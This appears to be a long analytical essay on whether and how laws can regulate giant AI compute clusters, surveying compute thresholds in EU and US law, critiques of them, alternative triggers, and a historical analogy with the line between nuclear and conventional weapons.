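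The number of uses depends partly on the amount of hardware. A laboratory might use a single H100 to study proteins one week and translate documents the next. Very few organisations need 100,000 of them working on one job for months, and a typical reason is to train a frontier model. In that respect, a training run on a giant cluster is more like the work of a uranium plant than a single chip's work is. The comparison no longer holds when the company finishes training and uses the same cluster to answer millions of customers, each with a different purpose. An inspector would then have to tell training from answering without reading the customers' data. That is easier than picking out every risky use, so the blogger's failure to find a method for the harder task doesn't show that the easier one is impossible.

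### Good at graphics and bad at AI

In his July 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that people in a world with far more consumer hardware would probably modify phone and laptop chips "so they couldn't train AI". His readers disagreed about whether such a chip was possible. One objected that AI and graphics both use linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices). He could imagine a chip that was inefficient at AI, but he thought one that was incapable of it would hardly be a chip at all, unless something intelligent was monitoring what it did.

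Other readers replied that the two tasks use matrices of very different sizes. A graphics program moves and rotates objects with four-by-four matrices, while a large AI model multiplies matrices with thousands of rows and columns. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations, but the two matrices and the answer together hold only 3n² numbers. For n = 4, that is 128 operations on 48 numbers, or fewer than three per number. For n = 4,096, it is about 137 billion operations on 50 million numbers, or roughly 2,700 per number. A chip designed for AI can therefore devote a large area to multiplication and keep it in use, as long as the data is stored close by. One reader described the result as a big block of silicon for multiplying matrices, with more general circuits beside it and a very large amount of fast memory. Few other common tasks need hardware designed this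 way.

The readers disagreed about how much the difference matters. One wrote that training without AI chips would cost about ten times as much, and another that ordinary hardware would run a large model several orders of magnitude more slowly. The rated speeds given earlier differ by a factor of about ten. If a gaming card costs $2,000 and an H100 costs $40,000, the H100 is 20 times the price for ten times the speed, so its buyers must be paying for more than speed. Much of the rest is memory and the fast links that let thousands of chips work together. The larger estimate is plausible for frontier models, which need both, but much less plausible for small models. One reader was fairly sure that his own PC could train a model with a few million parameters in a few days, and he said a model that size could produce coherent English.

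One reader looked into renting out his gaming card for AI training and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity. If gaming cards were close substitutes for AI chips, he would probably have been offered more during a chip shortage. This is only one person's experience, but it supports those who think the gap between the two is large.

A manufacturer probably could make a chip that is good for games and poor for frontier training, by limiting its memory and leaving out the fast links. People who edit video or run AI models at home would lose some of the benefit of better hardware. The chip could still train small models slowly, so Alexander's claim that it "couldn't train AI" is too strong. To block AI training of every size, the manufacturer would need to add a monitor of the type Doctorow described. One reader said he already avoided Nvidia's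 cards because the company restricted their use for mining cryptocurrency.

Another reader expected any definition of an AI chip to spread. Manufacturers would design chips that fell just outside it, those chips would become the cheapest way to train AI, and officials would widen the definition until it covered everything Turing-complete. The first step is realistic, since Nvidia cut down the H20 to comply with a rule, but the last step doesn't follow from it. Officials who wanted to catch the next chip like the H20 could lower the limit on memory or links without covering the computer in a dishwasher. They would have to go further only if much weaker machines became useful for dangerous training, so this argument also depends on the premise about falling cost.

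### Laws that protect computing

Opponents of control have begun to turn their view into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) treats owning and using computers as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution. Any state or local restriction on lawful private computing that infringes those rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. American courts apply a very similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that limit fundamental constitutional rights, and those laws often fail it.

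The Act protects "computational resources", which include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning. It contains no threshold of size, speed or training compute, so it covers both a pocket calculator and a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its examples of compelling interests include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances caused by data-centre buildings. Its one special duty on AI is that anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy. Whether a system is critical depends on the decisions it makes, not on the compute used to train it. A small program that helps to run a power station might therefore be covered, while a chatbot trained with 10^26 FLOP is exempt if its terms of use forbid unlawful content.

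Some descriptions of the Act are out of date. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says that the Act requires a shutdown mechanism and accepts only interests in public health or safety. The enacted text contains neither provision, though an earlier draft from the Montana Legislature did limit the interests to health and safety.

Other states have moved more slowly. New Hampshire's House passed a bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The House had rejected a constitutional amendment in January, as LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026) records. In Ohio, a House committee reported an amended bill in June 2026, the last step listed in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). South Carolina's legislators also introduced a bill.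 The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators to copy, has published a model bill that expressly covers cloud computing and data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

Montana's Act would do little to stop Plan A or MIRI's treaty. It binds only state and local governments, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it. It would matter more if the state tried to license large clusters. The Act doesn't distinguish giant computers from ordinary ones, but the state would have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored. That would be easier for a rule about clusters of 10,000 chips than for one about every computer in Montana, so any future state regulator would have a good reason to make the distinction.

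## The view that the law can draw a line where nature has none

A state could make that distinction without claiming that large clusters are naturally different in kind. Laws often divide a continuous scale at a point where nothing special happens. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 51 km/h needs only 4% more road to brake than a car at 50, but a city can still set its limit at 50. Most countries let people vote from the day they turn 18, though their judgment doesn't suddenly improve that day, and people don't worry that the voting age must eventually rise to 80.

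People who hold this view can accept most of what Doctorow and Togelius argue. A phone and a cluster are both universal machines, and there may be no amount of training compute at which AI suddenly becomes dangerous. A legislature can still choose a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute, or a computing speed, above which a legal duty applies.

The comparison with the voting age has limits. A company can avoid a threshold by stopping a training run just short of it, but nobody can put off turning 18. The same amount of training compute also produces a more capable model as methods improve, whereas 18-year-olds today are much like those of fifty years ago.

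### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call a requirement set by a fixed number a rule, and one that somebody must judge case by case a standard. "Drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, while "drive at a speed that is safe in the conditions" is a standard. A police officer with a radar gun can apply the rule in a second, and drivers know in advance whether they are complying. But the rule punishes a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road at dawn and lets off a reckless one doing 45 in fog. A court applying the standard could get both cases right, but it would have to hold a hearing for each.

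Which of them is cheaper depends on how often the question comes up, as the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A simple version of the comparison is:

cost = F + N × (a + e)

Here F is the cost of working out the law in advance, N is the number of cases, a is the cost of deciding one case, and e is the average harm from deciding it wrongly. A rule usually has a higher F and e but a much lower a, so it tends to be the better choice when N is large, as long as its mistakes aren't too harmful.

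Developers release many AI models each year, but only a few are near the frontier. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 new models, of which 50 are near the frontier, and that a thorough evaluation costs €1 million while checking a declared number costs €1,000. Evaluating every model would cost €10 billion. Checking the number for all 10,000 and then evaluating the top 50 would cost €60 million, but nobody would evaluate a dangerous model that fell below the line.

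### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made a detailed case for using compute in this way. A model with more training compute is generally more capable, and the developer can estimate the figure before training starts because runs costing tens of millions of dollars are planned in advance. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, without waiting until the model's abilities can be tested. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data.

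Compute also tracks cost, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, using an assumption about chip rental that they called optimistic. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to cheat. A developer can stay below the line by using less compute, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. If the threshold were based on a test score, the developer could train the model to do badly on the test without losing the ability being tested.

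Heim and Koessler treat compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss (the model's error in predicting its training text), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8, for example, and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. They would therefore use a compute threshold to decide who must notify the regulator and examine a model closely, but generally not to decide which safeguards the developer must finally adopt. Crossing the threshold could be enough to trigger some precautions, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Rules on copyright or on discrimination in hiring should not depend on compute.

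This makes the speed limit a poor comparison, because driving above the limit is itself the offence. Heim and Koessler give closer examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the risk thoroughly only if it does. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, without implying that a platform with 44 million is harmless.

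An arbitrary threshold is much easier to defend if crossing it leads to a test than if it leads to a ban. If a harmless model crosses a testing threshold, its developer loses some time and money. Under the agreement that MIRI's researchers drafted, a developer could not train a harmless model with 2×10^24 FLOP at all. The success of speed limits and screening levels doesn't justify that ban, though the researchers' caution may.

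### The lines in law

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, ties its heaviest duties for general-purpose models to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

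The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it matches the most advanced models in capability or impact, and a developer above that line may argue that its model lacks such capabilities. The developer has to show that a model above the line should be exempt, and the Commission has to show that a model below it should be covered. This is a fixed rule with a case-by-case standard on each side, which deals with much of the usual complaint that a fixed number misclassifies models near the line.

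A lower line determines which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines put it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, which the rule C = 6 × N × D puts at about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, shows that the working paper had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after a consultation, but did not claim that models change in nature at 10^23. It also treats the figure as indicative, so in exceptional cases a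 model above it may not count as general-purpose and a model below it may.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A package of amendments in July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that it did not delay the systemic-risk duties for the largest models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their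 training data.

The United States set a threshold first, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, how they protected it from theft, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The order also required anyone who owned a cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP/s to report its location and computing power, if the machines were in one data centre and joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second. The earlier example of 100,000 H100s would reach that speed at 16-bit precision, but the order didn't specify a precision, and at 8-bit about 50,000 would be enough. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

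In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that used more than 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues record in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that legislators later added a second condition, that the compute must have cost more than $100 million. This would have exempted cheaper runs as the price of computing fell. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, with the same compute threshold. It requires any developer above the threshold to publish a report when releasing a new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic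 risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

| Law | Line | What it triggers | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, with language, image or video output | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | in force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | in force, with fines since August 2026 |
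| US executive order | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | reports to the government | revoked January 2025 |
| US executive order | cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s | report of location and power | revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute | safety plan and duty of reasonable care | vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million revenue | model reports, incident reports, risk plan | in force since January 2026 |
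| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | incident reports, risk plan | takes effect January 2027 |

Only the cluster rule in this table concerned a computer, and it no longer exists. The others apply to models or the companies that make them. None of them restricts who may own hardware, and their thresholds are all far above what someone could train at home on a gaming card. They show that governments can choose a threshold and attach duties to it, but they are weak evidence about whether a government could license the machines themselves.

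The thresholds are arbitrary in that 10^26 could as easily have been 2×10^26, but regulators had reasons for choosing them. Heim and Koessler put the frontier of mid-2024 at between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The American threshold was above the frontier, so the order would apply only to models whose abilities nobody had yet seen. The European threshold also covered the best models already on the market. A threshold of 10^24 would have given a margin of safety, but it would also have burdened developers whose models later proved harmless.

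European governments have since argued about moving the line. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 tens of models were about to cross it and the Commission had not committed itself to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. People who expect any control of giant computers to spread to all computers would have predicted pressure to lower the line, but the pressure was to raise it, because each extra model covered costs its developer money and takes up officials' time. This is some evidence against the prediction, but only for a law that mostly demands tests and paperwork. An authority that had promised to prevent dangerous models altogether would have a strong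 reason to lower its limit as methods improved.

### Two models on either side of the European line

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. Llama has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them on every token, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion. The rule for training compute gives:

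Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Llama's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold, and DeepSeek-V3's is about a third of it. An official who used all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in the calculation would get 6×10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well above the threshold.

If the line separated two kinds of model, Llama should have been able to do things that DeepSeek-V3 could not. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama scored 88.6% and DeepSeek-V3 88.5%. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Llama scored 73.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2%, despite its smaller training run. DeepSeek was testing its own product and had five more months of published research to draw on, but even so, these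 scores give no sign that Llama belonged to a more dangerous class.

A conventional line can be defensible even if it separates two similar models, just as a voting age of 18 is defensible even though some 17-year-olds would vote more sensibly than some 19-year-olds. The bigger problem is that the two models were more than ten times apart in compute. Any line will misjudge some cases close to it, but this error extends over an order of magnitude, so moving the line slightly would not fix it. The Commission could designate DeepSeek-V3 if it judged the model equal to the most advanced ones, but then its officials would be applying that standard directly, and the compute threshold would have contributed little to the decision.

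### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold will probably fail to pick out the risky models. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or so before. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, used about 3.8×10^24 FLOP in training. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, used about a fifth as much and beat it on common tests. Developers also improve models after the main training run, by giving them access to other software or more computing time before they answer, and a threshold on training compute misses most of this.

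Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds and described the existing laws inaccurately. They saw the thresholds as a filter that only has to pick out models that might be dangerous, so that someone can examine them properly, and doesn't have to rank models correctly. They also distinguished gradual improvement in methods across the industry from deliberate evasion, and thought that the link between compute and risk would weaken slowly enough for regulators to adjust.

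That is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure, but DeepSeek-V3 shows where the answer is weak. A filter can catch many harmless models without causing much trouble, because the evaluation that follows will release them, but a dangerous model that it misses is never evaluated. Improvements in method cause the filter to miss dangerous models. They also reach developers at different times, so a company with better methods than its rivals can match them while staying below the line, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule.

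Hooker preferred a threshold that moves with current models over a number fixed in statute. Heim and Koessler considered a similar threshold, set at one tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. If that model used 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25, and it would rise automatically when someone trained a larger model. As long as giant computers kept growing, the threshold could never reach household computers, which would satisfy many people who fear that control will gradually expand. The drawback is that a model dangerous enough to need evaluation this year could fall outside the rule next year merely because someone had trained a larger one.

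### Measuring the danger more directly

If compute is such a loose guide, a regulator might do better to set limits on what it cares about. Some AI companies already use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs extra safeguards. A more direct approach is to limit the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

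Engineers can estimate such probabilities because they have long records of how parts fail. Nobody has a comparable record for terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues therefore thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, and keeping compute as the first filter. Capabilities indicate danger more directly than compute does, but testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company that would prefer to avoid regulation has an incentive to test less thoroughly.

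A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre suggested another measure, the number of people who use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as an error that millions of people rely on. It is much less useful for a model that a small group could misuse, and nobody can count users before release. So the rival measures mostly work as a second stage, after a measure that is easier to apply has picked out which models to examine.

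### Regulating companies instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed an easy-to-apply first test based on a company's spending rather than its models. They would regulate any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They offered the figure only as an illustration and left open what the company would then have to do, which could range from publishing its safety tests to accepting inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

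Critics of compute thresholds pointed mainly to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though its training had almost certainly used less than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Models of this type also do better when they have more time to think, so their abilities depend partly on computing that happens after training. A hundred small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even if each of them was below the threshold.

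Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubted that training compute is still easy to measure. When the first thresholds appeared, the initial training run accounted for about 99% of the total. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%. A regulator has to decide whether to count the compute one model uses to write practice problems for another, and the compute used in a run that crashes and restarts. Under the EU AI Act, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning count, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the initial run. A regulator can settle these questions, but a company near the threshold will argue for the answer that puts it below.

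American law already regulates many banks and insurers as whole companies, because financial products change quickly and a safe one can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it is badly run. Regulators approve drugs product by product, because a drug stays much the same once it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that AI is more like banking. For instance, a careless company could let a spy steal its training methods, and no rule about the properties of a model would cover that. They doubted that companies could avoid regulation by splitting themselves up to stay below $1 billion, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and a split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

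California's SB 53 goes part of the way towards this by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test. Spending is probably a better test than revenue, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing could train a frontier model, yet escape the duties that the law reserves for companies with revenue above $500 million.

A rule about companies would spare officials from deciding whether a home computer had become a giant one, because no household spends $1 billion a year on AI research and no improvement in laptops will change that. The line stays clear because it doesn't depend on how dangerous smaller machines become. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged this limitation. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, they wrote, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but no longer enough. Governments might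 then consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, which would pose "serious risks to personal liberty" and might not work without close international cooperation. They recommended spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure from attack, and said they had no very good answer to the rest of the problem.

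## What separates nuclear bombs from other bombs

Governments already place strict limits of this sort on nuclear weapons. The critic who asked Christiano in 2016 whether nuclear bombs differ in kind from other bombs plainly expected the answer to be yes, and he was mostly right about the physics. But nuclear bombs differ from other bombs in several ways, and only some of these are useful models for distinguishing giant computers from ordinary ones.

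### Fission and critical mass

Ordinary explosives rearrange atoms into new molecules, while nuclear ones change the atoms themselves by splitting or fusing them, as the university lecture *Nuclear Deterrence* explains. In fission, a neutron hits the nucleus of a heavy atom, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and the nucleus breaks in two. This releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, escape through the surface of the metal, or be absorbed by a nucleus that doesn't split.

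Physicists use k, the multiplication factor, for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If there are N₀ fissions in one generation, the number n generations later is:

N = N₀ × k^n

Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions, and each fission causes k more on average. If k is 0.9, there are about 5 fissions in the fiftieth generation after that, and the reaction soon dies out. If k is 1.1, there are about 117,000. Power station operators keep k at 1, so the reaction runs steadily. In a bomb, k is close to 2 and a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the eighty doublings needed to split about a kilogram of uranium take less than a millionth of a second.

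Whether k reaches 1 depends largely on how many neutrons escape. A large lump has less surface for its volume than a small one, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount at which k is exactly 1. For a bare sphere, it is about 52 kg of uranium-235 or 10 kg of plutonium-239. Surrounding the metal with a shell that reflects neutrons lowers the critical mass, and squeezing the metal to twice its density cuts it to a quarter. The Nagasaki bomb used both methods and needed only about 6 kg of plutonium.

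The change at k = 1 is a very good example of a natural line, although a pile of uranium just below the line still reacts. A stray neutron that splits one nucleus there starts a chain of 1/(1 − k) fissions on average, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. This increase lets an experimenter find the line without crossing it. Enrico Fermi's team did this in Chicago in 1942. As they stacked uranium and graphite in layers, they measured the rising number of neutrons and predicted which layer would make the pile critical.

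### Two sudden changes

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, pointed out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons may be thinking of either of two sudden changes. One is the historical jump in the power of explosives. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that nobody by 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, pound for pound. The best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and by 1960 the figure was 5 million. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the 1945 jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or over 3,000 years under other assumptions. The other change happens inside a single pile of fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction). Little happens as people add to the pile until it reaches critical mass, and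 then the reaction runs far faster than they assembled the pile.

Grace argued that critical mass explains very little of the historical leap. Older explosives also work by chain reactions, though chemical ones, and physicists discovered fission only in 1938. Even if bombs had improved gradually from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of normal progress.

The larger cause is the energy in the fuel. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) includes a table that gives 4.6 megajoules per kilogram for TNT and 142 for hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel listed. The lowest nuclear entry, the radioactive decay of tritium, is about 584,000, with nothing in between. Uranium fission is about 81 million, over 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. The Nagasaki bomb was only 4,500 times as effective as the same weight of TNT because it weighed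 about 4.7 tonnes and split only about a kilogram of its plutonium.

But a new technology can at first use a rich energy source badly. Grace noted that the first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined ones were only a little faster. She thought nuclear bombs couldn't start this way because nothing explodes below critical mass, so the first one that worked was bound to be powerful.

A commenter objected that engineers can make a nuclear bomb almost as weak as they like. If the chain reaction starts too early, for instance, the bomb blows itself apart before much of the fuel has split. Another reader replied that this matters only if a weak bomb is easier to make than a strong one, because otherwise nobody will bother to make the weak one first. That seems right to me, but it means the gap in power between the first nuclear bombs and their predecessors depends on economics as well as physics.

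The people who use the comparison rely on different parts of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared an AI that becomes able to improve itself to the pile, so his argument depends on AI having a counterpart to critical mass. A regulator who wants a compute threshold to mark a real change in what models can do needs such a counterpart too. The 2016 critic needed only a wide gap between two classes of weapon. Togelius's argument depends on neither, because it is about how hard a bomb is to make. Grace warned that someone who vaguely remembers that AI is like nuclear weapons, and that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, shouldn't conclude that AI will too.

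How large a leap nuclear bombs were depends on whether explosive power is measured per dollar or by weight. AI Impacts put TNT at about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. An early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it equalled, or $111,000 with a share of the development cost. The evidence is thin, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of the bomb, but Grace (2015) also found little or no immediate gain in explosive power per dollar in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. The gain by weight was large, and it mattered to air forces because they had to carry the bombs. Delivering the Nagasaki bomb's 21,000 tons as TNT would have taken about 2,300 fully loaded B-29s, the largest American bombers of the war.

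### Where the two kinds of bomb overlap

American engineers later made nuclear weapons far smaller than the one dropped on Nagasaki. A few soldiers could fire one of them, the Davy Crockett, from a jeep. Its W54 warhead weighed 51 pounds and had a lowest yield of 10 tons of TNT, according to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*. The army deployed the weapon from 1961 to 1971. According to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), 396 spectators watched a test from about two miles away on 17 July 1962. After an initial radiation check, troops drove into the blast area and manoeuvred there for almost an hour. Brookings puts the yield of that test at 18 tons.

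The largest conventional bombs are in the same range. In 2017, the most powerful non-nuclear weapon in the American arsenal was the GBU-43/B, or MOAB (Collins, 2017, *What to Know About the GBU-43/B, 'Mother of All Bombs'*). It yields the equivalent of about 11 tons of TNT. Russia claims to have tested a conventional bomb that yields 44 tons.

| Weapon | Yield (tons of TNT) | Weight | Yield compared with the same weight of TNT |
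|---|---|---|---|
| W54, lowest setting | 10 | 23 kg | about 430 times |
| MOAB | 11 | 9,500 kg | about 1.2 times |
| Russian bomb (claimed) | 44 | about 7,000 kg of explosive | about 6 times |
| W54, highest setting | 1,000 | 23 kg | about 43,000 times |
| Nagasaki bomb | 21,000 | 4,700 kg | about 4,500 times |

Nuclear and conventional bombs overlap in yield but are far apart in the last column. The Russian bomb releases more energy per kilogram than TNT because it uses oxygen from the air instead of carrying its own. Even hydrogen burning in air releases only about 30 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, which is still far less than the weakest W54.

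People can also match a small nuclear weapon by piling up ordinary explosives. Brookings estimates that the W54's lowest yield was two to four times that of the fertiliser bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, so a few such truck bombs could have matched it. DW's *What makes MOAB the Mother of All Bombs?* (2017) describes two much larger explosions. The collision of two ships at Halifax in Canada caused one of 2,900 tons in 1917, and British engineers set off 3,200 tons on the island of Heligoland in 1947. Both were larger than the W54's highest yield.

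The death tolls of nuclear and conventional bombing also overlap. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The fires killed roughly 100,000 people, though estimates vary. According to Wellerstein's *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020), the Hiroshima toll is probably unknowable. The history website Bunk quotes his low and high estimates as about 70,000 and 140,000. Someone judging weapons only by how many people they killed would have had no clear reason in August 1945 to put the new bomb in a class of its own. The obvious difference was that a single aircraft had caused destruction that previously required hundreds.

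Nuclear bombs also emit deadly radiation, a difference that death tolls don't show. The lethal range of a blast shrinks with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb with a thousandth of the yield has a tenth of the range. The lethal range of radiation shrinks even more slowly, and in very small nuclear weapons it exceeds that of the blast. The Davy Crockett's radiation could probably have killed soldiers about 400 metres away who would have survived a TNT explosion of the same yield.

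Radiation can also identify a nuclear explosion that is too weak to identify by its force. North Korea's test of October 2006 was so small that, from the seismic record alone, it might have been a failed nuclear bomb or a tunnel full of ordinary explosives. American aircraft then collected radioactive debris from the air, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear.

### Schelling and the rule against use

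If a 10-ton nuclear bomb does roughly what a 10-ton conventional bomb does, it isn't obvious why an army may use one and not the other. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and conflict, had worked on this problem since the late 1950s, when he wrote an essay on nuclear weapons and limited war. He thought the limit on using nuclear weapons depended mainly on what each side expected of the other. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he noted that "conventional" can mean either ordinary or established by agreement. By about 1960, nuclear weapons could be smaller than the largest conventional explosives, but people still treated them as different, which he called "simply an established convention".

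President Eisenhower's government tried to get rid of the moral distinction between nuclear and other weapons. In 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the distinction false and wanted to break it down. Later that year a policy document put nuclear weapons on the same footing as other munitions. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets as one would use a bullet, though he never did. By 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and that after 19 years without their use, any decision to use one would be political and of the highest order. Schelling inferred that the years of restraint had become a reason for more restraint.

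Some people he described thought the difference was too obvious to need an argument. Others reasoned that armies can agree on "none" more easily than on "only small ones", because once they have used a small weapon there is no natural place to stop. Critics twice raised this objection to the neutron bomb, which was designed to kill with radiation while doing relatively little damage to buildings. They feared that commanders would be tempted to use it and that larger weapons would follow. Energy experts in the 1970s even rejected a plan to make electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, apparently because they wanted all nuclear explosions to remain unacceptable.

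Schelling found the same all-or-nothing quality in limits unrelated to nuclear physics. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. During the Korean War, American aircraft didn't bomb air bases in China, and Chinese aircraft touched down in North Korea on their way to attack. Both sides could see where the border at the Yalu River was, even though physics didn't put it there.

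This is the best evidence that a line can hold even when crossing it causes no jump in effects, so it bears directly on compute thresholds. But the nuclear line took decades of restraint to build, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has no such history. Zero is also a stronger focal point for agreement than a round number, because people who oppose moving the line from zero can point to the difference between none and some.

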